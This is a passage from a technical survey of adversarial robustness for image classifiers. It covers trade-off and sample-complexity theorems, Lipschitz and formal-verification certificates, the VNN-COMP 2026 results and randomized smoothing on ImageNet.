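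The example resembles the fragile but predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. Yang and colleagues (2020) replied that such a trade-off need not exist for images, because image classes are well separated. CIFAR-10 images from different classes differ by at least about 0.2 in the ℓ∞ norm, while the usual perturbation radius ε is 0.031. If images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives every point the label of the nearest image in the collection is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on that collection, because a perturbed image stays within ε of its original and more than ε from every image of another class.

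But that rule needs the labels of the test images, and the separation of a finite collection is weak evidence about images outside it. The example of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, although the trade-off provably holds there. Among 50,000 random inputs from it, every two would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in some coordinate, far more than twice the attacker's 0.084. A better argument is that people still label perturbed photographs correctly, which shows that the perturbation leaves enough evidence in the picture for an accurate answer. The accuracy that defended networks lose in practice would then reflect how hard it is to learn to use this evidence, rather than a limit on all classifiers.

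### More examples for robustness than for accuracy

One obstacle to learning is a shortage of data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes of normally distributed points in d dimensions, one centred at θ and the other at −θ. If each coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, d is 3,072, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 4.8, a single example x with label y is enough to learn a linear classifier with about 99% accuracy on new inputs. The classifier's weights are yx.

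If an attacker may change each coordinate by 0.25, the same classifier's accuracy drops to about 50%. Each of its weights contains a useful part of size 1 and noise of typical size 4.8. This noise mostly cancels out on a random new input, but an attack like the fast gradient sign method makes it add up. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n. With five examples, the accuracy under attack is back above 99%.

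The theorem concerns what happens as d grows and the noise grows in proportion to d^(1/4). One example is always enough for 99% clean accuracy. For robustness at radius ε, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has a robust error close to 50%, whatever kind of classifier it produces, so a better architecture cannot remove the need for more data. At the size of a CIFAR-10 image, however, the gap in my worked figures is only fivefold.

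The gap also depends on the data, as the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) concludes from several such models. Schmidt and colleagues give an example in which every coordinate of an input is exactly +1 or −1 and agrees with a class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs no extra examples, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. Rounding removes the perturbation here, whereas in some of the 2018 defences it only hid the gradient. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding such a rounding step greatly reduced the number of training images that a robust network needed.

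Colour photographs do not allow this workaround. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its accuracy on test images was about 87% without an attack and only 47% with one, so its robustness was mostly limited to images it had trained on. This gap is consistent with a shortage of training data, as is the current top network's use of 300 million synthetic images. Neither fact shows that the square-root rate holds for photographs.

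### Smooth fits need many parameters

More data can itself require a larger network. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can amplify a change in its input, so when it is small, the output changes gradually. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a lower bound on this constant for networks that fit noisy data.

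They assume n independent examples in d dimensions, with labels between −1 and 1 that the input does not fully determine. Even the best possible prediction then has some average squared error, the noise level. The inputs must concentrate in the way described above, on a scale where a typical input has length about 1. The network has p parameters of bounded size, and its output depends smoothly on them. With high probability, every such network whose training error is below the noise level by a fixed amount has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

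√(nd / p)

up to logarithmic factors. To get below the noise level, a network has to memorise some of the noise.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L and random labels that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. By concentration, the function's outputs lie close to one value for nearly all inputs. For at least one of the two labels, the probability that the output is close to it is therefore only about exp(−d/L²). About half of the examples carry that label, so the chance of fitting them all is about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. For this purpose, a family with p parameters contains roughly eᵖ different functions. The chance that any of them fits is negligible unless p is at least of the order of nd/L².

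CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. With 50,000 parameters, roughly the minimum for fitting 50,000 labels, the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of 55. It gives 12 for a million parameters, 4 for ten million and 1 for 154 million. The rate is close to the best possible. Placing a smooth bump of the right height around each training point takes n(d + 1) parameters and keeps the Lipschitz constant bounded however large n and d are, provided the points are well separated.

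A smooth fit to noisy labels requires a large network, but size doesn't guarantee smoothness. The theorem bounds the Lipschitz constant only from below, so a network with a billion parameters may still be extremely steep, and ordinary training isn't designed to find the smoothest fit. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites two proofs that trained two-layer networks have adversarial examples. A large Lipschitz constant also doesn't show that typical inputs are vulnerable, since it measures only the function's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data while its squared slope, averaged over inputs, is exponentially small.

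The formula also gives only a rate, not a usable number. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the result to dependent data and to networks with several outputs, and it states explicit constants. For 50,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, its version of the original theorem applies only if the training error is at least 0.69 below the noise level. Since the noise level is at most 1, the labels would have to be close to coin tosses. Even under the most favourable of these conditions, with the remaining constants set to 1, the proven bound for 50,000 parameters is about 0.06 instead of 55.

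Bubeck and Sellke nevertheless compared the rate with experiments, calling the exercise highly speculative. They guessed that MNIST digits vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, which implies that a robust fit needs between one and ten million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predicted that a robust fit would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robust networks of the time had.

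Concentration is the least important of the assumptions, because *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a related law without it. The noise assumption is harder to drop, because a small, smooth network might perfectly fit labels that contain no noise. The law also does not apply to a network whose training stops before it memorises the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which stopping early improved robustness.

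### Accurate networks of fixed size that must be unstable

In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) describe classification problems for which every ReLU network of given dimensions is either inaccurate or unstable, although a stable and accurate network of other dimensions exists. Their Theorem 2.2 relies on data constructed to produce this result.

In a simple case, the first coordinate of an input is 1/1.5, 1/2.5, 1/3.5 and so on, with smaller values generally rarer, and the correct labels alternate between 0 and 1. The true rule depends only on the first coordinate, which it divides into bands that get narrower towards zero. But the second coordinate also reveals the label, because it is 0 whenever the label is 0 and a tiny number δ whenever the label is 1. Whoever constructs the data first learns the attacker's perturbation radius ε, then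 chooses a δ smaller than ε.

Given enough random training and validation examples, the theorem has three conclusions, which hold together with high probability:

- *Success.* Some network of the given dimensions labels every training and validation example correctly and minimises the training loss. It only has to divide the second coordinate by δ.
- *Instability.* For any network of these dimensions, however trained, a single perturbation smaller than ε, which changes at most two coordinates, leads to errors on at least q of the examples. The correct labels do not change.
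- *A stable alternative.* A network of different dimensions labels all the examples correctly, along with every point within a certain small distance of them.

To prove the instability, we set the second coordinate of every example to zero, so that all the examples lie on a line with alternating labels. Along a line, a ReLU network's output is made up of straight pieces, and on each piece it can switch between the two labels at most once. A network with 100 units in one hidden layer has at most 101 pieces, so if the labels alternate many more times than that, it must get some of them wrong. Adversarial training can't help, because no network of this size can follow the labels without using the offset. The stable network uses only the first coordinate and has enough hidden units to follow every band. The theorem proves that this network exists, but not that it can be computed.

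How many examples are enough depends on the network's size. Let r and s be the numbers of training and validation examples, t the allowed chance that the conclusions fail, and M the product of (width + 1) over all hidden layers. The condition, numbered (2.3) in the paper, is

r + s ≥ C · max{ t⁻³, (qM)^(3/2) }

Take q = 1 and t = 0.1. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, M is 101 and the right-hand side is about 1,015 C. With 50 hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, M is 1,001⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, and the right-hand side is about 10²²⁵ C. The theorem doesn't specify C, but the inequalities in its proof require it to be about four million. The small network would then need about four billion examples, and the deep one would need more than any data set could contain.

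The theorem therefore implies nothing about a deep network of realistic size. Its condition is sufficient but may be far from necessary. Fewer examples might also force instability, but showing this would take another proof. Bastounis and colleagues go too far in concluding that standard deep learning has no remedy because it fixes the architecture before training. Engineers choose an architecture with the size of the data set in mind, whereas in the theorem the network is fixed first and the data set then grows without limit.

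The alternative network's guaranteed stability radius is also tiny, about 10⁻⁶⁸ for the smallest data set that meets the theorem's condition for 100 neurons. The network ignores the second coordinate, so changes there don't affect its output, but changing the first coordinate by slightly more than this radius could move the rarest examples into another band.

Experiments support the mechanism better than the theorem does. Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 104 units on a version of this problem with only a few bands. A stable and accurate network with this architecture exists for this version, so network size is not an obstacle. With an offset of 0.0001 in the second coordinate, the networks learned the offset instead of the true rule, whether they were trained on 7 examples or 5,000. Without the offset,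 they failed to learn the true rule from 5,000 examples but learned it from 10,000.

Thesing and colleagues found the same with small pictures of a light stripe on a dark background. The task was to tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones, but in the 60 training images the two kinds also differed very slightly in brightness. The trained network correctly labelled all 1,000 test images that had the same brightness difference. When the difference was reversed, a change a person could not see, it mislabelled every one of 1,000 images.

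## Certificates from Lipschitz bounds and formal verification

A certificate guarantees that no perturbation of an image within a given radius changes the network's prediction, whereas a failed attack rules out only the perturbations it tried. One method limits in advance how fast the network's scores can change with its input (a Lipschitz bound), so that a single run on the image yields a certified radius. The other, formal verification, determines which scores an already trained network can produce within a given ball around the image.

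### From margin to radius

If a network has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, a perturbation of length r changes its list of class scores by a list of numbers of length at most Lr. Suppose class i has the highest score. If its score changes by a, and the score of another class j changes by b, then the lead of i over j changes by a − b. This is never larger in size than √2 · √(a² + b²), and so never larger than √2 · Lr. The worst case is a fall in score i matched by an equal rise in score j. The prediction therefore cannot change within

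radius = margin / (√2 · L)

With a margin of 0.5 and a Lipschitz constant L of 1, the certified radius is 0.5 / 1.414, or 0.354. The result applies to the trained network itself and requires no assumptions about the data or the attacker's method, but L must be a valid bound.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness without such a bound. Brau and colleagues measured the margin of an ordinary network, ResNet-56, at increasing distances from a CIFAR-10 image. It fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 had a margin of only 0.34 on the same image, but this was enough to certify its prediction within a distance of about 0.24.

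The obvious way to bound L is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. A matrix's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input, and the ReLU's constant is 1. In the small network with two inputs, the three matrices have constants of about 4.2, 10.6 and 1.4, and their product is 63. At the input (0, 1), where the margin is 5, this gives a certificate of 0.056, less than a third of the exact distance of 0.186.

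The product of the layers' constants is exact only if each layer stretches most the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, but together they change nothing. Twenty such layers, alternating, have a true constant of 1, while the product is about a million. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the numerical bounds for standard pretrained networks vacuous.

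### Layers that preserve length

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects every input without changing its length, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Multiplying the constants of orthogonal layers therefore gives the exact constant of their composition. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training is difficult, and Brau and colleagues classify methods for doing this by where they impose the constraint.

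- *A penalty in the loss.* Training adds a cost that grows with the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix. This is simple, but the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal, so the constant is only nearly 1.
- *A parameterisation.* Training adjusts free numbers θ, and a formula such as exp(θ − θᵀ) turns them into an orthogonal matrix. For a 2 × 2 layer the result is a rotation by θ₂₁ − θ₁₂ radians, whatever the four numbers are. The constraint holds exactly, but the formula has to run for every layer at every training step.
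- *Optimisation on the manifold.* The matrices start out orthogonal, and each update moves them along the curved surface (the manifold) of orthogonal matrices. In the 2 × 2 case, an update turns the rotation a little further instead of adding something to each entry.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reduced the manifold method's computation enough to make it practical for very large networks. An exact update needs a matrix exponential, but the updates of a large network are small, so the first few terms of the exponential's series are usually enough. The method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the training data to remove the accumulated error.

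The rest of the network has to preserve distances too. A ReLU shrinks them by setting negative numbers to zero, so LipNeXt instead takes absolute values of three quarters of the coordinates. Convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, are harder to handle. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution of a single-channel image, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel and uses the orthogonal matrices for the mixing. Without the shifts, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 85.0% to 62.2%.

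Attention, the central operation of the transformers behind chatbots, does not fit this scheme because it has no finite Lipschitz constant. It replaces each item in a sequence by a weighted average of all the items, with weights that depend on products of items. Take three items with the values t, s and −s, and set all learned weights to 1. The first item then becomes

(t·exp(t²) + s·exp(st) − s·exp(−st)) / (exp(t²) + exp(st) + exp(−st))

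At t = 0, the slope of this expression in t is (1 + 2s²)/3. That is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, so no single number bounds it for every s. If the items are limited in size, a bound exists, but it may be huge. Replacing the products with squared distances gives a finite constant, but it grows with the length of the sequence. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

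### What LipNeXt achieves

The largest LipNeXt networks have two billion parameters. On ImageNet, one trained for a radius of 36/255 has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified robust accuracy of 41.2%. Another, trained for a radius of 1, has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified robust accuracy of 22.4%. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison classifies 91% of the clean images correctly, so certified robustness still means much lower accuracy.

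At radius 1, the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison by Hu and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 14.2%, so LipNeXt gains about eight points. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt gains 3.6 points over the best earlier network trained on the same photographs, but only half a point over an 86-million-parameter network that was also trained on synthetic images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet.

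Width helped more than depth. On 400 of the ImageNet classes at radius 1, making a 32-layer network four times as wide, from 64 million parameters to a billion, raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers gave no improvement. On CIFAR-10, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Certified accuracy no longer fell once Hu and colleagues added synthetic images. Their largest CIFAR-10 network has 92.7% clean accuracy, and certified accuracies of 81.7% at radius 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. These results are consistent with the theorems that smooth fits need many parameters and robust learning needs more data, but they don't test the rates in those theorems.

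These radii are small. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255, the standard attack size on RobustBench, can have an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or 1.74. A radius of 36/255, or 0.14, is about a twelfth of that. It allows one colour value of one pixel to change by 36 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values to change by about two thirds of a level each. The gap is larger for a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, where an ℓ∞ change of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 6.1.

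Zhang and colleagues used the same inequality to detect attacks. If a perturbation of length ε has changed the prediction, the margin of the new prediction is at most √2 · Lε, so a system that refuses every input with a margin at or below this bound refuses every successful attack. It also refuses some clean inputs. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they replaced the unknown L with a local estimate, so the proof covers only some attacks. At radius 0.5, one of their detectors refused 93.6% of clean images, which makes it hardly usable with an ordinary network. With an adversarially trained network, it refused 32.2%.

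### Exact verification

A verifier takes a trained network, an input and a ball around that input, and searches the ball for a point where the prediction changes. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds such a counterexample or proves that none exists. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown".

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is this hard because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. In a formula made of clauses such as "p or not q or r", each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The unit relu(q − p − r) outputs 1 if p = 0, q = 1 and r = 0, the only combination that violates the clause, and 0 for all other combinations of zeros and ones. The expression p − relu(2p − 1) is zero only if p is 0 or 1. With one such term for each clause and each variable, the formula has a solution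 exactly when some input makes every term zero. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every such formula quickly, which no known method can do.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many actual problems are easier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved every problem in a test set of 100 networks that encode random formulas with up to 100 variables.

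The Reluplex verifier keeps a trial value for every quantity in the network and repairs those that violate an equation. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that Reluplex delays splitting a ReLU into the cases "on" and "off" as long as possible, because every split can double the work. Its main test was a prototype of ACAS Xu, which uses 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each to advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

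### Intervals and lines

Exact methods become practical if bounds that are quick to compute can settle most cases first. Interval arithmetic, the fastest way to compute such bounds, replaces each number in the network with a range and adds, scales and clips the endpoints.

In the small network's ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around (0, 1), x₁ lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and x₂ between 0.9 and 1.1. The first hidden layer's three outputs are then between 0.5 and 1.5, exactly 0, and between 0.8 and 1.2. Carrying these ranges through the remaining layers gives class 1 a score of at most 4.7 and class 2 a score of at least 5.7, which proves that class 2 scores higher everywhere in the ball. This method can prove the result for radii up to 0.117, while it actually holds up to 0.159.

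Interval arithmetic loses precision because it does not track when two numbers depend on the same input. For example, relu(x) − relu(x) is always 0, but if x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives each term the range [0, 1] and their difference the range [−1, 1]. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

Linear relaxations keep track of these dependencies by using linear functions of the input to bound each unit from above and below. A unit that stays on or off throughout the ball needs no approximation, so relu(x) − relu(x) on [0, 1] comes out as exactly 0. If a unit's input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, its output lies in the triangle bounded below by 0 and z and above by the line u(z − l)/(u − l). In the small network, only one unit can switch within the relevant radii. The triangle then shows that class 2 leads by at least 7 − 44ε, which gives the exact radius,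 7/44.

With more switching units, the triangles themselves introduce error. If x ranges from −1 to 1 in the same example, the triangle allows any output between 0 and 0.5 at x = 0, so two separate units that both compute relu(x) can differ by 0.5 in the relaxation. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) computed the best possible bounds from this kind of layer-by-layer relaxation and found them loose in every case it tested. Its framework covered all earlier verifiers based on linear programs, so better engineering of those verifiers could not have made their bounds tight.

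Some methods get around this barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives a relaxation for a single unit that is tighter than the triangle, and other methods bound several units jointly. But *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that even joint relaxations remain incomplete, however much computation they use. They become complete only if one also splits the input region or rewrites the network without changing the function it computes.

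The best verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases. The verifier first tries bounds that are quick to compute on the whole ball. If these don't prove robustness, it picks a unit that could be on or off and bounds the two cases separately. Within each case that unit is affine, so its triangle relaxation and the resulting error disappear. In the small network there are only two cases, and checking both gives the exact radius. The method is efficient when good bounds settle most branches early.

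### Networks that suit the proof

Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds for one network and tight bounds for another that computes the same function. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives two networks whose outputs range from 0 to 1 for inputs between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic yields exactly that range for one network and a range from 0 to 1.5 for the other.

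They proved that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network such that interval arithmetic applied to the network gives the true range of f on every box in the region to within δ at each end. The proof cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from bumps whose interval bounds stay within [0, 1], so only a few slices can contribute error.

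This result is stronger than ordinary universal approximation, which does not ensure that there is a proof that takes little compute. But like ordinary universal approximation, it only shows that a suitable network exists, without limiting the network's size or covering the networks people have trained. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to many other activation functions, and *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) extends it to the rounded arithmetic that computers use.

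Some loss of precision is still unavoidable. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, interval arithmetic also reports that output as possible on some box strictly inside the smallest box containing both points. If a network's score is negative at −1 and 1 and positive at 0, for instance, it must cross zero on both sides of 0. The score is positive everywhere between the two crossings nearest 0, but there is a smaller interval between them on which interval arithmetic cannot rule out a score of zero. For example, the score 1 − relu(2x) − relu(−2x) is positive for all x between −0.5 and 0.5, but interval arithmetic can prove this only for ranges less than 0.5 wide.

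So every ReLU network that classifies these three points correctly has a true property that interval analysis cannot prove. This is consistent with the existence theorem, because the tolerance δ allows failures on boxes where the true score comes within δ of zero.

In practice, engineers train networks to be easy to certify. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas certified training minimises an upper bound, often computed with intervals. In 2019, Baader and colleagues reported that the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 was 32.04%, with a clean accuracy of 49.49%. A network in the 2026 competition has 35.49% certified and 57.19% clean accuracy at the same radius, and its proposer describes it as state of the art. At the smaller radius 2/255, another network has 66.04% certified and 83.54% clean accuracy.

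The progress at 8/255 is small, and loose proofs are no longer the reason. The verifier left only 1.34% of the test images undecided, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%. The top network on RobustBench withstands the standard attacks on 73.71% of images, but nobody has proved its robustness. Training a network to be easy to verify evidently makes it much less robust.

### The 2026 competition

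The verification competition VNN-COMP gives every tool hardware of equal cost and a time limit for each problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026 there were 11 teams and 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems. Vibecheck, which Wehbe and Bak built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

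Nearly a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, so the total is weak evidence about large networks. The table shows the winner's results on some of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
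| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but only one pixel can change in some of its 18 problems. The transformers have only two or three layers and a clean accuracy of about 60%, and they are tested at a radius of only 1/255. Architecture and perturbation size can evidently matter more than the number of parameters. The unsolved shares for the transformers and the CIFAR-100 networks overstate the difficulty of a typical image, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both sets, left out images that simple linear bounds can handle.

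A tool called ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems and received full points because nobody produced a counterexample. But this set also leaves out images on which a strong attack succeeds, so a false proof would be hard to expose. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other sets. Even α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues set a long-term goal of having tools output proofs that others can check.

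Rounding is another source of error. Most verifiers use exact real arithmetic in their analysis, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, so a prediction very close to a boundary can depend on the software that computes it. Rounding also affects Lipschitz certificates. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable faults in a published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance. A common method for computing a matrix's Lipschitz constant also approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large.

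### What a certificate leaves out

A correct certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but not that it is right, because the formula for the radius uses the margin of whichever class the network scores highest. The LipNeXt network with 57.0% clean accuracy misclassifies 43% of the ImageNet test images, and some of those errors may have large radii. Certified robust accuracy excludes them only because the test images have labels, which new images lack when the network is in use.

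A certificate also holds only for the norm used to compute it. On a CIFAR-10 image, a proof for the ℓ∞ radius 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, since the whole change may fall on one colour value. Neither norm describes the effect of moving a camera. One set of 100 problems in the competition covers camera movement, for networks that recognise objects in indoor scenes. The winner proved 93 of these problems and refuted six, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

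## Certificates from averaging over random noise

Lipschitz networks need special layers, and exact verification scales poorly to large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by certifying a new classifier built from any trained network, called the base classifier. The new classifier runs the base classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the majority vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the largest radius around an input within which the vote shares alone guarantee that the answer stays the same.

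### From votes to a radius

To make a noisy copy, one adds an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier assigns a noisy copy to its most frequent class A, and p_B the same probability for the runner-up. The vote then stays with A under every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

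Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and the remaining 0.01 of the probability all goes to one other class, then R is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
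2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first batch would bias the count in its favour.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A from this count, by a method that gives too high a bound with probability at most 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the candidate and a radius, using 1 minus the bound for p_B. Otherwise abstain.

With this choice of p_B, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as A, the bound on p_A is 0.989 and the radius is 1.15. If only 1,000 copies are used and 990 are classified as A, the radius is 0.99.

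The certified radius is finite even when the classifier labels all n noisy copies A, because p_A could still be slightly below 1. The chance of this result is p_Aⁿ, which equals 0.001 when p_A is 0.001^(1/n), so that value is the lower bound on p_A. For 100,000 copies the bound is 0.99993, which caps the radius at 3.81σ. A million copies would raise the cap only to 4.35σ, so a large radius needs strong noise.

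### Why the worst case is a half-space

Suppose an attacker shifts the input x by δ, a perturbation of length r. This also shifts the cloud of noisy copies. A point z is more common in the new cloud than in the old one by the factor

exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²))

which grows as z moves in the direction of δ. The share of A falls most if A occupies the points where this factor is smallest. Those points form a half-space, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

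To contain a share p_A of the old cloud, the half-space must extend a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x. The shift brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by r, so the share of A drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). By the same argument, the share of B rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). A stays ahead as long as

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ

and solving for r gives the formula. In the example with σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 1 can cut the share of A from 99% to 63%, but no further. If the base classifier really has such a flat boundary, the vote changes just beyond 1.16, so the vote shares cannot justify a larger radius.

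These inequalities amount to a Lipschitz bound on the score Φ⁻¹(p) of each class. A perturbation of length r changes each score by at most r/σ, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ. The lead of A over B shrinks by at most 2r/σ, so A stays ahead as long as r is less than the original lead divided by 2/σ, which is R again. The bound 1/σ depends only on the noise level and holds for any base classifier, whereas the constant of a Lipschitz network depends on its weights.

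Voting over noisy copies gives a useful certificate even with the zigzag network, which has 99% clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy. If the network's narrow strips of wrong answers continue beyond the interval from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, it classifies about 99% of the noisy copies of any input correctly. The vote then has a certified radius of 0.23 at every input, although the network itself is still fragile.

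### Results on ImageNet

On a 224 × 224 colour photograph, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, which is 167 times the radius of 1.16. Ordinary networks do badly on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noisy photographs. The resulting smoothed classifier reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. At the time, no other kind of certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

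*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids retraining by putting a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The certificate remains valid because the theorem holds for any base classifier, including this combination. Certified accuracy was low at first but rose sharply when *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, as the denoiser.

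A diffusion model learns to recover an image x from √α · x plus noise of variance 1 − α, for many values of α. For smoothing, one chooses α so that (1 − α)/α = σ² and multiplies the noisy image by √α. If σ is 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, α is 0.8 and the scaled noise has variance 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which equals the 1 − α used in training. Generating an image takes many denoising steps, but Carlini and colleagues use only one for smoothing. This is faster, and classifiers were more accurate on the resulting images. They attribute the higher accuracy to the fact that each further step adds new noise and can only destroy information about the original.

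Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network, first to represent the same image similarly at neighbouring noise levels and then to classify noisy images directly. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, kept the diffusion model but chose σ separately for each image. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

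| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 |
| *Denoised Smoothing*, 2020 | 33.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

In every row but the last, the accuracies at different radii may come from different noise levels, so a single classifier may not achieve all of them. Small differences may also be due to chance. Lei and colleagues tested 500 photographs and Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000, so the standard errors are up to 2.2 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively.

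Lei and colleagues report an average gain of 5.3 points over diffusion denoising, but they compared their network with a rerun of that method that used a smaller classifier and reached only 61.0% at radius 0.5. Compared with the original diffusion denoising figures, their network is worse at the two smaller radii and slightly better at the two larger ones. All three recent methods certify more than twice as many photographs at radius 1 as the Lipschitz network LipNeXt, which certifies 22.4%. Carlini and colleagues had the advantage of extra training data.

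### Accuracy lost to noise

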